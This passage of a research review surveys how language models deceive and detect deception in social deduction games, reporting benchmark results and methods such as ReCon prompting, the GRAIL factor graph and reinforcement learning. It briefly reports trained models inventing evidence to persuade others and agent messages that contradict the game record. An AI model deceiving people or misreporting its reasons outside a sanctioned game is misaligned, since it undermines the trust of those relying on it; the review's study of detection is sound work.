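In another of Patel's games, a town played by Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the Demon, Jules, but Evil found a way to benefit from his execution. One of the Good players, Harper, was the Saint, and Evil wins immediately if the town executes the Saint. An Evil player, played by Claude Opus 5.5, could become the new Demon if Jules died. She joined the calls to execute him but added that if the game continued after his death, the town should execute Harper next, because his claim to be the Saint would be the last thing left unexplained. Harper called this a "fair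 deal".

The condition could not test whether Jules was the Demon, because the game would continue either way. If he was innocent, the real Demon would still be alive, and if he was guilty, the Evil player would replace him. Harper was right about Jules but had accepted a test he was bound to fail.

Such positions are not rare. In 1,560 games on Clocktower Radio, a site that runs Clocktower games between models, this kind of successor took over 137 times and players executed the Saint 71 times. Evil won 629 of the games, so executing the Saint can account for at most about 11% of its wins.

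### Honest players who look guilty

The observers in *WOLF* tended to suspect the Seer and the Doctor, whose roles require secrecy. In one of Foaster's games, the village lost its Witch, a Kimi K2 player named Oscar, to the same suspicion.

Oscar was also the mayor. On the first morning he announced that the Witch had saved Katia, which only the Witch or a wolf could have known. Katia, the Seer, then said that Oscar was the Witch and had saved her. Oscar denied it and called her claim a trick. He argued that a real Witch would never reveal whom she had saved, although he had just done so himself. A villager noticed the contradiction and concluded that Oscar knew what had happened in the night because he was a wolf, and the village exiled him.

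The villager was right that Oscar had secret information and was lying about it. But a Witch has a good reason to hide the role from the wolves, so the lie did not show which side he was on. Oscar could have avoided the problem by admitting his role once Katia revealed it, since his denial no longer hid anything from the wolves.

Speaking up early can be just as dangerous. On the first day of several games, a Seer correctly accused the mayor of being a wolf, and the loyal players voted the Seer out for being reckless. Grok 4, playing a Witch, put 70% of its suspicion on one of these Seers because the wolf's orderly questions seemed to be helping the village. In another game, villagers played by Gemini 2.5 Flash exiled the Seer because his accusation lacked the quotations and clear chain of reasoning that the wolf mayor's rules required.

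Asking for evidence that everyone can check is usually sensible, and it exposed several wolves in Foaster's games. But the Seer's best evidence is a private vision that nobody else can inspect, so a village that ignores everything it can't verify will ignore its best-informed member. Wolves can also supply checkable evidence, since they can quote the transcript as accurately as anyone.

### Bandwagons and shared mistakes

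A vote doesn't always express a belief about who is guilty. In one of Foaster's games, two wolves built a case against a villager called Bob, complaining that he gave no examples to support his accusations. The Witch, played by GPT-5-mini, then voted for Bob, partly to avoid a split vote, which can help the wolves. The village exiled him by four votes to one. A player who counted the Witch's vote as an independent judgment about Bob would have given it too much weight.

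Suppose the village has narrowed the wolf down to A or B, and each loyal player's own impression is right 60% of the time. You think it is B, but the two players before you vote for A. If they are loyal and judged independently, their two impressions outweigh yours, and A is 60% likely to be the wolf. If the second player only copied the first, the two votes reflect only one impression, which cancels yours out and leaves the chance at 50%. If the first voter was the wolf and the second copied him, neither vote gives you a reason to abandon your view.

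Copying other players' votes also removes the advantage of voting as a group. If five loyal players vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right 68% of the time. If four of them copy the first, the majority will be right only 60% of the time.

Copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 made this kind of shared mistake in a few dozen games of Clocktower. In one game, Emily had used her role's power to prove that she was Good. She then argued that Susan could not be the Investigator. Poisoning normally makes a player's information unreliable, but Emily claimed that even a poisoned Investigator would get true information about her role. The game has no such exception. Three of her teammates repeated the false rule almost word for word, did not question it in their private reasoning, and voted to execute Susan.

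Susan turned out to be the Demon, so Good won. Scoring only the votes would count this as successful detection by four players, but Emily had based her argument on a rule that didn't exist, and the other three had accepted it. Her teammates had good grounds to trust her loyalty, but they also trusted her knowledge of the rules. If a town trusts the Demon, as Harper's did, he can spread a false rule in the same way.

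In another game, the group rejected a lie for the wrong reason. Emily was the Empath, who learns how many of her two living neighbours are Evil, and her number was two. The Demon, again called Susan, claimed that this was impossible, although she admitted in her private reasoning that Emily was right. Nobody gave the simple answer, which was that the game had two Evil players and both could be sitting next to Emily. Instead, one player raised an irrelevant point about another role, the Spy, and most of the others repeated it.

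Using the same model for every player probably makes such mistakes more likely, because an argument that fools one copy has a good chance of fooling the others. A second opinion from the same model also adds less than one from a different model. Foaster, Clocktower Radio and Patel also filled each team with copies of one model, so their results may overstate how easily players in a mixed group would make the same mistake.

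Influence over the group can matter separately from accuracy. Fu's *Who's the Impostor?* reports 90,720 rounds of the Impostor Game, a simpler game in which three of four players receive the same word and the fourth, the impostor, receives a related one. Players describe their words and then vote on who the impostor is. Players who were more central in the network of votes tended to belong to more effective voting coalitions, with a correlation of about 0.87. Both measures come from votes, so part of that relationship may follow from how Fu defined them. Giving players information about their teams did not improve coordination, and games with that information went worse than games without it.

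### A player who wants the village's vote

In Mittal's version of Werewolf, the ten players include two wolves and a Jester, who wins only if the others exile him. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B each played 20 games, filling every role. In half the games, the Jester could read notes on what had worked for previous Jesters.

The Jester won about 55% of the games, the villagers 37% and the wolves 8%. As a control, Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager and had GPT-4.1 play 11 games. The villagers won all of them, compared with 35% in the matching games with a Jester. Mittal attributes the drop to a failure to reason about what the Jester wants.

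That reading may be too harsh on the villagers. Mittal asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to infer the roles from public transcripts, and it identified the Jester 25.1% of the time, about the same as guessing at random among four roles. Suppose a village can tell that three players look guilty but not which of them is the Jester. If it exiles them in random order, it will remove both wolves before the Jester in one game out of three. Night kills complicate the comparison, but 35% is close to that rate. Another judge might find clues that DeepSeek missed, and the villagers could also have chosen not to exile anyone.

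The wolves are better placed to avoid voting out the Jester because they know each other. If anyone else looks guilty, that player must be either the Jester or a wrongly accused loyal player. Exiling the suspect helps the wolves a little if the player is loyal but loses them the game if it is the Jester. Their instructions also warned that a suspicious player might be the Jester. Even so, wolves played by GPT-4.1 helped vote him out on the first day in 13 of 20 games. This looks more like a failure to use what they knew than a failure to detect deception.

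The Jester's notes helped DeepSeek most, raising its wins in that role from three games in ten to seven. Many of these notes were about imitating a wolf. The villagers' wins fell from six to three, and the wolves' from one to none. With ten games in each condition, though, the size of the change is very uncertain.

### How often villages pick the right target

GPT-5 was by far the strongest of Foaster's original seven models. The Decoder gives it an overall Elo rating of 1492 and a win rate of 96.7%, which matches 58 wins in 60 matches. Foaster also rated each model separately as villager and as wolf. The last column below shows how often the village exiled a loyal player on the first day when that row's model played the wolves.

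| Model | Elo as villager | Elo as wolf | Loyal player exiled on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1476 | 1508 | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1360 | 1163 | 60% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1274 | 1077 | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1273 | 1103 | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1239 | 1107 | 41% |
| Kimi K2 | 1091 | 1168 | 53% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1030 | 931 | 14% |

Models that play well as wolves don't always play well as villagers. Kimi K2 was the second-best wolf but the second-worst villager, and Qwen3 ranked third as a villager but sixth as a wolf. Each pair of models played only ten matches, so small differences in the ratings mean little.

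Foaster calls the last column "manipulation success", but a village that exiled a survivor at random would pick a loyal player 60% to 67% of the time. Three of the five survivors are loyal if a loyal player dies on the first night, and four of six are if nobody dies. GPT-5's wolves did far better than that range. Gemini 2.5 Pro's only reached the bottom of it, and the other five models' wolves fell below it, so villages facing those five did better than chance.

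Villages could beat chance without being good at recognizing lies. The Seer sometimes knew a wolf by the first morning, and several wolves gave themselves away by revealing whom they had attacked the night before, which a villager couldn't have known. Wolves played by gpt-oss-120b repeated each other's defence so closely that a villager accused them of reading from the same script. GPT-5 usually avoided these mistakes as a wolf, which made it a harder test of lie detection.

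Google's Game Arena leaderboard provides less evidence about the villagers' side. On 22 January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in Werewolf. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) credits them with noticing when a player's public claims conflicted with that player's votes and using this to build agreement. But the overall rating also rewards lying well as a Werewolf, so their rank doesn't establish that they were the best at detecting lies.

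*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) scored accusations directly. In its game, five players secretly choose before each mission whether to be Cooperators or Defectors. Defectors learn everyone's role and try to sabotage the mission by playing harmful cards, which Cooperators sometimes have to play too. After discussion, each player can name a suspected Defector or nobody. An accusation succeeds only if a majority of the Cooperators name the same player.

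The score for an individual accusation depends on how many of the other four players are Defectors. The final column shows the average score, calculated from the scoring formula, for a Cooperator who accuses someone at random.

| Defectors among the other four | Correct accusation | False accusation | No accusation | Random accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | −1.25 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 2.00 | −1.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
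| 3 | 1.33 | −1.75 | −0.50 | 0.56 |

The 12 models averaged about 1.1 to 1.7 points, well above what guessing or never accusing anyone would have scored in these cases. If there were always one Defector and the models always accused someone, those averages would mean they were right about 45% to 56% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The real percentages could be quite different, because the number of Defectors varied and a model also scores 1 point for accusing nobody when there are none.

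Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate accuser, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most successful Defector. Across all 12 models, models that accused more accurately also tended to deceive more successfully. Both top scores call for some caution. Claude chose to defect in only 5% of missions, perhaps 60 in all, mostly in the fantasy and criminal versions of the game. Gemini chose to defect 80% of the time, so it had fewer chances to make accusations as a Cooperator. Because Gemini was the most frequent Defector and never played against a copy of itself, it probably also faced fewer Defectors than other models did, and the score gives more credit for a correct accusation when Defectors are scarce.

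Better detection doesn't guarantee better results. Across nine models in the Impostor Game, Fu found a correlation of about 0.61 between detection accuracy and outcomes, with *p* = 0.17. This is weak evidence, because a correlation at least this strong would appear 17% of the time if there were no relationship. The large number of games, 90,720, adds little certainty because the correlation has only one data point per model. An ordinary test on nine models would give *p* of about 0.08, so Fu may have used a different test or fewer models. With nine models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.9, which includes both no relationship and a very strong one.

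### Whether models lie better than they detect

*LieCraft* found that models' skills at deceiving and at detecting deception tend to rise together. Olson and colleagues write that deception capabilities advance faster than methods for detecting them. Many of the examples above, in which a clever lie fools a whole group of listeners, could suggest something similar about the models' own skills, but *LieCraft* has no common scale for comparing the two.

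Win rates don't provide such a scale either, because they depend on the rules. Villages won 10% of games in *WOLF* but 73% under Game Arena's standard rules, so neither figure alone shows whether models are better at lying or at detecting lies.

In Clocktower Radio's games, Good won 931 of 1,560, or 60%. Each match is two games with the same roles, and the models swap teams for the second so that neither benefits from having the easier side. Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* describes other choices that affect the balance. Software replaces the human storyteller, and it always gives false answers to players whose information is unreliable in certain ways, while a human might sometimes give them true ones. Before acting, the models must also consider several possible explanations of what has happened. According to the site, this improved play considerably, even for models that already reason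 before answering.

Of the 27 models on the leaderboard, 25 won more often as Good than as Evil. One did equally well on both sides, and DeepSeek V3.2 won 13% of its games as Good and 37% as Evil. Since the rules and software may favour Good, these figures don't show that the 25 are better at detection. DeepSeek V3.2 still stands out because it did much worse on the side on which most models won more often.

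Some models on the leaderboard have almost the same overall rating but quite different results by side. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rated 1691, won 81% of its games as Good and 45% as Evil. DeepSeek V4 Pro, rated 1684, won 67% and 63%. Models averaged about 58 games on each side, which gives a typical percentage a margin of error of about 12 points, so the contrast is only suggestive. Across all 27 models, success as Good and success as Evil correlate at about 0.73. This fits the pattern in *LieCraft*, though a model that happened to face weak opponents would look better on both sides.

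Comparing older and newer models from the same developer avoids some of the problem of balance, because both face the same rules.

| Older and newer model | Wins as Good | Wins as Evil |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, V4 Pro | 13%, 67% | 37%, 63% |
| Kimi K2.5, K2.6 | 63%, 69% | 41%, 62% |
| GPT-5.2 (Low), GPT-5.4 (Low) | 72%, 79% | 47%, 52% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (Reasoning), Grok 4.3 | 67%, 55% | 37%, 43% |

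DeepSeek improved much more as Good than as Evil, Kimi improved more as Evil, and GPT improved slightly on both sides. Grok 4.3 did better as Evil but worse as Good, although it isn't a direct successor to the Fast model. Most of the smaller changes are within the margin of error, and the models didn't necessarily play the same opponents. The table doesn't support a general rule that lying improves faster.

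Patel's tests include newer models and also show a large improvement. He ran 386 games, each with one model as the whole Good team and another as the whole Evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. That gap implies Astra would win about 92% of games between the two. The 386 games were spread over several models, though, so this estimate may rest on few games in which they played each other.

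The gap combines lying and detection, but it limits how lopsided the improvement can be. If Astra plays Good and Evil equally often and wins 92% of its games overall, it must win at least 84% on each side, because it can't win more than 100% on the other. Suppose that when Opus 4.6 plays itself, Good wins 60% of the time, as in the average Clocktower Radio game. Astra would then be at least 24 percentage points better than Opus 4.6 as Good and at least 44 points better as Evil.

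Those are minimum improvements and depend on the assumed balance, so they don't show which skill grew more. They do suggest that during 2026 models became considerably better at winning as the uninformed side, as well as at deceiving it. It is less clear how much of the uninformed side's improvement came from catching lies, since a Good team also wins by using its powers well, remembering the evidence and agreeing on a target.

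Patel's account is a single-author blog post, and he chose its two detailed examples because the Evil team's play impressed him. They show that current models can carry out an elaborate deception against other strong models, but not how often it works. Games in which the Good team quietly compares notes and executes the Demon on the third day are less memorable, so he would probably be less likely to choose them even if they were more common.

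## Methods that make models harder to fool

Researchers have tried to make models harder to fool by prompting them to reflect before they speak, tracking suspects in a separate program, and training them on thousands of games. Most report win rates, so a method may seem to improve lie detection when it has instead taught a model to coordinate votes or lie better.

### Prompting a model to think twice

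*Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an Evil player who suggests replacing a Good team member with an Evil one, supposedly for balance and to help reveal who is Evil. Even with step-by-step reasoning, a model playing an ordinary Good player concluded that Evil players could help the mission succeed.

Their remedy, recursive contemplation or ReCon, is a series of prompts. The model starts with the discussion so far, its private information and its latest guess about the roles. It then goes through five steps:

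1. It guesses the other players' roles again.
2. It writes private thoughts about the game, based on those guesses.
3. It drafts a speech.
4. It asks how each role, Good and Evil, would react to that speech.
5. It revises both the thoughts and the speech, and the other players see only the final speech.

Only the first two steps of ReCon deal directly with finding liars. In the fourth step, which Wang and colleagues call "second-order" reasoning, the model considers how others will see it. This mainly helps a player such as Merlin avoid revealing his role. The AVCORP detector's second-order beliefs are about what a suspect wants the listener to think, and ReCon does not prompt the model to consider this. If the model believes a lie in the first step, the later steps may only help it present its mistake more persuasively.

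In the 2023 tests, ChatGPT and Claude won more games as Good with ReCon than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and removing any component of ReCon reduced their success. GPT-4 also rated ReCon's responses higher on all six criteria that Wang and colleagues gave it, including logic, persuasiveness and concealment. None of the criteria measured whether the model had guessed the roles correctly.

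A later paper, *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, tested ReCon on GPT-4.1 in six-player Avalon without special roles. Over 60 games against three kinds of Evil team, ReCon won 30% as Good. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length without needing such prompts, won 27% and 65%. The comparison did not include GPT-4.1 without ReCon, so it doesn't show whether the prompts helped.

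Zhang and colleagues tested prompts on small models playing the loyal side in Werewolf. One prompt made the model state its beliefs about hidden roles, and another made it plan how to influence the other players. The table shows how often the loyal side won.

| Model | Neither prompt | Beliefs only | Influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% |
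| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% | 21.5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% |

Using both prompts helped every model, by 3 to 13 percentage points. With 200 games per condition, a difference of less than about 8 points could be chance, so the improvement across all models is more convincing than any of the smaller gains alone. Qwen3-4B did worse when it planned how to influence other players without first stating its beliefs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model that persuades others without a sound view of the roles can unite the village against the wrong person.

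In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tried more elaborate prompting. GPT-5 read records of Qwen3-4B's games and wrote a strategy guide for each game. The guides raised Qwen3-4B's win rate by about 6 points on average over six games. Clocktower Radio similarly reports that even models that already reason before answering play better when they must consider several explanations. Prompting still seems to help, but none of these later tests compares a current frontier model with and without ReCon.

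### Tracking roles in a separate program

Language models can misjudge hidden roles even when nobody is lying. In one example from *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, two of five players are Evil. A mission with Alice and Bob fails, then another with Carol and Dave fails. Each pair must contain an Evil player, so Eve must be Good. The 8B and 70B versions of DeepSeek-R1 failed to work this out.

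The researchers therefore built GRAIL, an Avalon agent that leaves this calculation to a factor graph, a network that links unknown facts to the evidence and rules that constrain them. The unknowns are the players' roles, and the evidence is the public record of teams, votes and mission results. One part of the graph rules out any assignment of roles without exactly two Evil players. Another part uses the record to estimate how likely each player is to be Evil.

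A small neural network makes these estimates. The researchers trained it on records of more than 100,000 online games, without any chat, though they found 2,500 to 5,000 games would have been enough. Unlike the earlier hand calculations, the network needs no assumption about how often Evil players sabotage missions, because it learns from what players did.

Suppose GRAIL is Good and the network gives the other players, A to E, the invented probabilities in the second column of the table below. GRAIL first converts these to odds. A's odds are 0.60 / 0.40, or 1.5, B's are 1, and C's are 0.67. A pair's relative weight is the product of its members' odds, so AB has a weight of 1.5 and BC has a weight of 0.67.

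For each player, GRAIL then compares the most likely pair that includes the player with the most likely pair that doesn't. For A, these are AB and BC, so GRAIL's belief that A is Evil is 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.67), or 69%. This method, called max-product belief propagation, finds the most likely complete assignment, but the result for each player is not an ordinary probability because it ignores all the less likely pairs.

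| Player | Network's estimate | With exactly two Evil players | After C says something suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 69% | 60% |
| B | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| D | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| E | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The last column shows the results when GRAIL also uses the chat. A language model reads the current round's messages and GRAIL's current estimates, then outputs whether suspicion of each player should increase, decrease or stay the same. The software converts this answer into a starting probability of 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β or 0.5, where the researchers choose β. If β is 0.1, "increase" gives 0.6, which multiplies the player's odds of being Evil by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. This raises C's odds from 0.67 to 1, and the probabilities for A and B fall because only two players can be Evil.

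GRAIL limits what a liar can achieve through talk. With its β parameter at 0.1, a speech can change the odds that a player is Evil by a factor of at most 1.5 in that round. The language model writes GRAIL's messages but doesn't choose its votes. After the first mission, GRAIL approves a team only if it thinks every member is more likely Good than Evil. The researchers found that agents without the graph could be too compliant. A Good team using Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, did worse than one using the 70B version because it gave in when Evil players asked to join missions.

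The same limit also makes GRAIL underuse good evidence from chat. A claim that proves someone lied leads to the same adjustment as a vague bad impression. The language model also sees only the current round's chat, so it can easily miss a contradiction with something a player said two missions ago.

### Which part of GRAIL does the work

The researchers also tested two reduced versions of GRAIL, one without the language model's adjustments and one without the graph. The full version won most often with every size of Llama. The version without the graph got much worse as the language model got smaller, while the version without the adjustments still won 75% of its games with the smallest model. Much of GRAIL's resistance to deception therefore comes from the record of votes and missions.

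Larger language models interpreted the players' discussion more accurately. When a judgment of "increase" is counted as an accusation, the 8B model had an F1 of 0.47, the 70B model 0.60 and the 405B model 0.73, compared with 0.57 for accusing all five other players. Raising β, the weight given to the language model's judgments, from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered the accuracy of GRAIL's beliefs from 0.89 to 0.76 with the 8B model. With the 405B model, accuracy stayed between 0.88 and 0.90.

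GRAIL, using GPT-4.1, won 68% of its games against the same three kinds of Evil team that ReCon faced. That is too close to DeepSeek-R1's 65% to show that either is better at finding Evil players. GRAIL needed much less computation, though, producing about 4,000 tokens (pieces of words) per game, compared with 45,000 for the reasoning agents.

### GRAIL against human liars

The researchers then tested GRAIL against people in 15 sessions with 44 student volunteers. In each session, two participants played Evil and one played Good alongside three AI agents. Each group played one game with GRAIL in the three agent seats and one with o4-mini, and the researchers varied which came first. In one session, a fourth agent replaced an absent participant.

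Participants did not know they were playing with AI. The researchers ran two groups at once so that six people were in the room, the number of players in one game. They also split the agents' messages into sentences and added delays of five to seven seconds to imitate typing. Some participants still realized that not all the players were human.

The Good team won 10 of 15 games (67%) with GRAIL and 4 of 15 (27%) with o4-mini. The difference was not quite statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (*p* = 0.054). The 95% Wilson intervals are 42% to 85% for GRAIL and 11% to 52% for o4-mini, so GRAIL was probably better, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

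The comparison also favours GRAIL because the researchers used o4-mini instead of DeepSeek-R1, which had done about as well as GRAIL against other models but was too slow and unreliable for live games. There were no games with four human Good players, so the 67% doesn't show that GRAIL plays better than a person would in its place.

The votes give more direct evidence about detection. The researchers treated each vote as a prediction of whether the proposed team contained an Evil player. GRAIL's predictions had a higher F1 score than those of o4-mini (*p* = 0.010) and the human players (*p* = 0.007). However, people may approve a team they distrust, for example to avoid five rejections in a row, so their votes may understate how well they had detected Evil players.

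After each game, participants rated the Good players from 1 to 5 on how much they had contributed and how helpful their comments had been. The Evil players rated GRAIL's comments the most helpful, with an average of 3.88, followed by the human Good player's at 3.57 and o4-mini's at 2.95. The Good participants rated GRAIL higher than o4-mini on both helpfulness (3.69 versus 3.40) and contribution (3.90 versus 3.50).

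Across all ratings, GRAIL scored significantly higher than o4-mini on both questions. Its lead over human players on helpfulness was significant only in a one-tailed test (*p* = 0.035), which tests for a difference in one direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.07. Participants knew who had won when they gave their ratings, and may have rated GRAIL higher because its team won more often.

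GRAIL was less certain about who was Evil when playing against people than against models, and its adjustments for what players said changed its beliefs more. The researchers conclude that people were the better liars. These games of Avalon still left out Merlin and the Assassin, so Good players had no secret to protect and could concentrate on finding Evil players.

### Training on wins and losses

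A model can also learn from the results of its own games. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in two stages. It first imitated turns from 292 games that stronger models had won. It then played one seat, with frozen copies of the imitation-trained model as teammates, against a team played by Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from Google.

For this second stage, the researchers used GRPO, the method that also trained the AVCORP detector, with wins and losses as the main reward. Each update used eight games from each of 36 starting positions, for a total of about 52,000 games over 180 updates. If all eight games from a position end the same way, the model learns nothing about winning from them. *Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues) describes a related problem in self-play, where models behave so similarly that the results become predictable and training stalls.

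He and colleagues trained the model on three games:

- Werewolf.
- Undercover, in which two players receive a slightly different secret word from everyone else.
- Insider, in which one player already knows the word that the group is trying to guess.

They also tested it on three games it had not trained on:

- Spyfall, in which one player doesn't know the group's secret location.
- Chameleon, in which one player doesn't know the secret word.
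- The Resistance, which is Avalon without the special roles.

The table shows how often the model won against Gemma, averaged over both sides.

| Qwen3-4B | Trained games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| With GPT-5's strategy guides | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 81.1% | 54.4% |

The gain on the trained games is reliable, because a repeat of the main run reached 81.4% and ten runs of a lighter version averaged 75%. The gain on the held-out games is less certain. He and colleagues reported the main run at the point where it did best on those same games. The repeat run peaked at 51.4% and then fell to 38.1%, which is no better than the untrained model. The ten lighter runs, with no such selection, averaged 45.8%, so a gain of about 7 points on new games is more typical than the 16 points in the table.

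Zhang and colleagues had found that training only on wins and losses was unreliable. The imitation stage may explain some of the difference, because it first taught Qwen3-4B to play sensibly, but neither group tested this directly.

### How much of the improvement is detection

The win rates in the table are averages over games in which the model had to find the hidden players and games in which it was one of them. He and colleagues also report a separate win rate for each side over all six games.

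| Opponent and side | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, as the majority | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Gemma, as the hidden side | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, as the majority | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, as the hidden side | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

About 45% of the total improvement against Gemma came from playing the hidden side, where the model had to avoid getting caught. In the held-out games, 110 of the model's 196 wins came in two deceptive roles, the Chameleon and the Resistance spies.

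Reinforcement learning improved the model's results against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not trained against, only when it played on the majority side. This suggests that its new ways of deceiving worked mainly on Gemma, while the skills it learned on the majority side were more general.

After training, the share of the majority's votes that went to a hidden player rose from 41% to 82% in the trained games and from 38% to 64% in the held-out games. A random first vote would be right 25% to 50% of the time, depending on the game, so the untrained model did little better than guessing. The trained model voted better, but it could have done so without recognizing more lies.

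In Werewolf, for example, Seers announced what they had learned in 63% of their speeches after reinforcement learning, up from 35% after imitation. In one game, the Seer said she had inspected Donald and found him innocent, then accused Kathleen and Laura of pushing the group to target Shirley. The three other loyal players, including Shirley, repeated the accusation almost word for word. All four voted for Kathleen, who was a werewolf, but the other three had shown no sign of judging the evidence for themselves.

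After reinforcement learning, 43% of the model's speeches nearly duplicated an earlier speech, up from 19%. Calls for a vote appeared in 32% of speeches, up from 2% in the untrained model. Only the share citing specific evidence fell, from 22% before training to 19%, although Claude assigned these labels and He and colleagues found it less reliable at recognizing evidence.

Copying may also have helped players recognize their own side. The trained model filled every seat on its team during the tests, so its players might have trusted one another because they spoke alike. He and colleagues did not test whether it could find liars with unfamiliar teammates. The trained model also copied its opponents when it played on the hidden side, so a similar model could easily fool villagers who trust familiar phrasing.

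Continuing training from 180 to 240 updates lowered the held-out win rate to 44.7%, entirely because deception got worse. Spies in The Resistance won 25 fewer games and the Chameleon won 18 fewer, while the other held-out roles together won eight more. The majority's votes in those games stayed about as accurate as before.

### Rewarding correct suspicion

Researchers can also reward a model directly for identifying the liar. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this in a text version of Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor. Their model, a version of RWKV with 1.5 billion parameters, reads what each crewmate has seen and what the others have said. After every message, the software asks each living crewmate for the probability that each player is the impostor. The training penalty is

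listening loss = −log *p*(true impostor)

using natural logarithms. A crewmate who gives the real impostor a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39, while one who gives 90% has a loss of only 0.11.

A second reward teaches crewmates to speak usefully. After each message, the speaker's reward is the change in the sum of the probabilities that crewmates assign to the correct impostor. For example, if three crewmates assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 afterwards, the sum rises from 0.9 to 1.3 and the reward is 0.4. Impostors train on the opposite reward.

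The untrained models won fewer than 20% of their games as crewmates. Training on game rewards alone helped, but the crewmates still struggled to identify the impostor. Even a model that had already learned to identify the impostor soon lost the ability and voted as if every suspect were equally likely to be the impostor. The full method's win rate was twice that of training on game rewards alone. The listening loss produced most of that gain, and the speaking reward relatively little. After several rounds of training against impostors who adapted to them, the crewmates still won 51% to 56% of their games.

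Some of those wins came from finishing tasks, and crewmates could also identify the impostor from what they saw, such as a player leaving the room where the body was. The results therefore don't measure lie detection alone, but they show that a model can learn to identify liars better when its training rewards that directly.

The speaking reward also led crewmates to sometimes invent evidence, because it rewarded them for making others believe the right conclusion whether or not their evidence was true. This may have taught listeners to trust confident stories. Sarkar and colleagues report that impostors sometimes fooled the crew by copying the way crewmates talked and accusing someone else. Crewmates who had not witnessed the murder tended to support other players' claims, including the impostor's.

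Zhang and colleagues trained all the loyal players together, rewarding them for correct role guesses and for coordinating votes. In nine-player Werewolf, the resulting model won 72% to 96% of its 100 games against each of nine wolf models. But its F1 for identifying the wolves was only 0.52 to 0.64. If there were three wolves, as is usual with nine players, accusing all eight other players at the start would score 0.55. The model may have won mainly by getting its team to vote together on moderately good guesses.

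Blind raters also scored the model higher at reading other players after training, at 2.25 out of 5 compared with 1.35 before. Zhang and colleagues describe the raters as human but also mention possible overlap between the evaluator and Qwen3.7-Plus, one of the wolf models, so a language model may have supplied many of the ratings.

### Cost, transfer and checking the reasoning

Prompting takes the least work to set up, but ReCon needs several model calls for each turn. GRAIL needs few resources to run once someone has built its graph and collected a few thousand game records. Reinforcement learning required tens of thousands of games between language models, but the trained model needs no extra software or special prompts to play.

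ReCon's questions would suit almost any game with hidden roles. GRAIL would need a new graph and new data for each game, and would probably be less useful in Werewolf, which has no missions to provide hard evidence. CTRL-D is similarly limited in Diplomacy, because it can assess only promises that mention specific orders.

Trained models can carry some skills to new games, but success in one game poorly predicts success in another. He et al. trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 32 billion parameters, and all three won 81% to 82% of the time in the games they were trained on. In games left out of training, they won 37%, 54% and 56% of the time, respectively.

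GRAIL's reasoning is the easiest to check because a researcher can see how much suspicion came from talk, remove that adjustment and calculate whether the vote would change. The neural network's estimates are harder to explain, and GRAIL's messages are not a reliable account of its reasons. The messages contradicted the game record 9% of the time with the 405B version of Llama and 25% of the time with the 8B version.

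ReCon's written guesses about roles are easy to check against the actual roles, but the model may not base its vote on them. The crewmate models trained by Sarkar and colleagues report a probability after every message, so a researcher can see which lie changed the probability, but not why.

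## How models compare with human players

A model that catches other models lying may still be worse than a person at finding a liar. Comparing models with people is difficult because few studies give both the same evidence and ask them the same question. The human players also differ in experience, from paid participants who have just learned the rules from a video to rated competitive players.

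### How well people spot lies

Outside games, people detect lies only slightly better than chance. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without special training or aids. On average they were right 54% of the time, correctly identifying 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

Those figures give an AUC of 0.54 for yes-or-no verdicts. The observers in *WOLF* scored 0.565, and Llama scored about 0.55 on Diplomacy messages. These similar scores don't show that models match people, because the judges assessed different lies with different labels.

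Most laboratory studies use equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data, examines how this even split affects measured accuracy. People judge truths correctly more often than lies, so their overall accuracy depends on the proportion of each. The same judges would be right 60% of the time if one statement in ten were a lie, and 48% of the time if nine in ten were.

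Bond and DePaulo also found that people tend to believe the person they are talking to. Mafia players know from the start that someone at the table is lying, so they may be less trusting. They can also use votes and deaths as evidence, and they choose one suspect from a group instead of judging one statement. The 54% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often we should expect a player to find the mafia.

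### The human Mafia games

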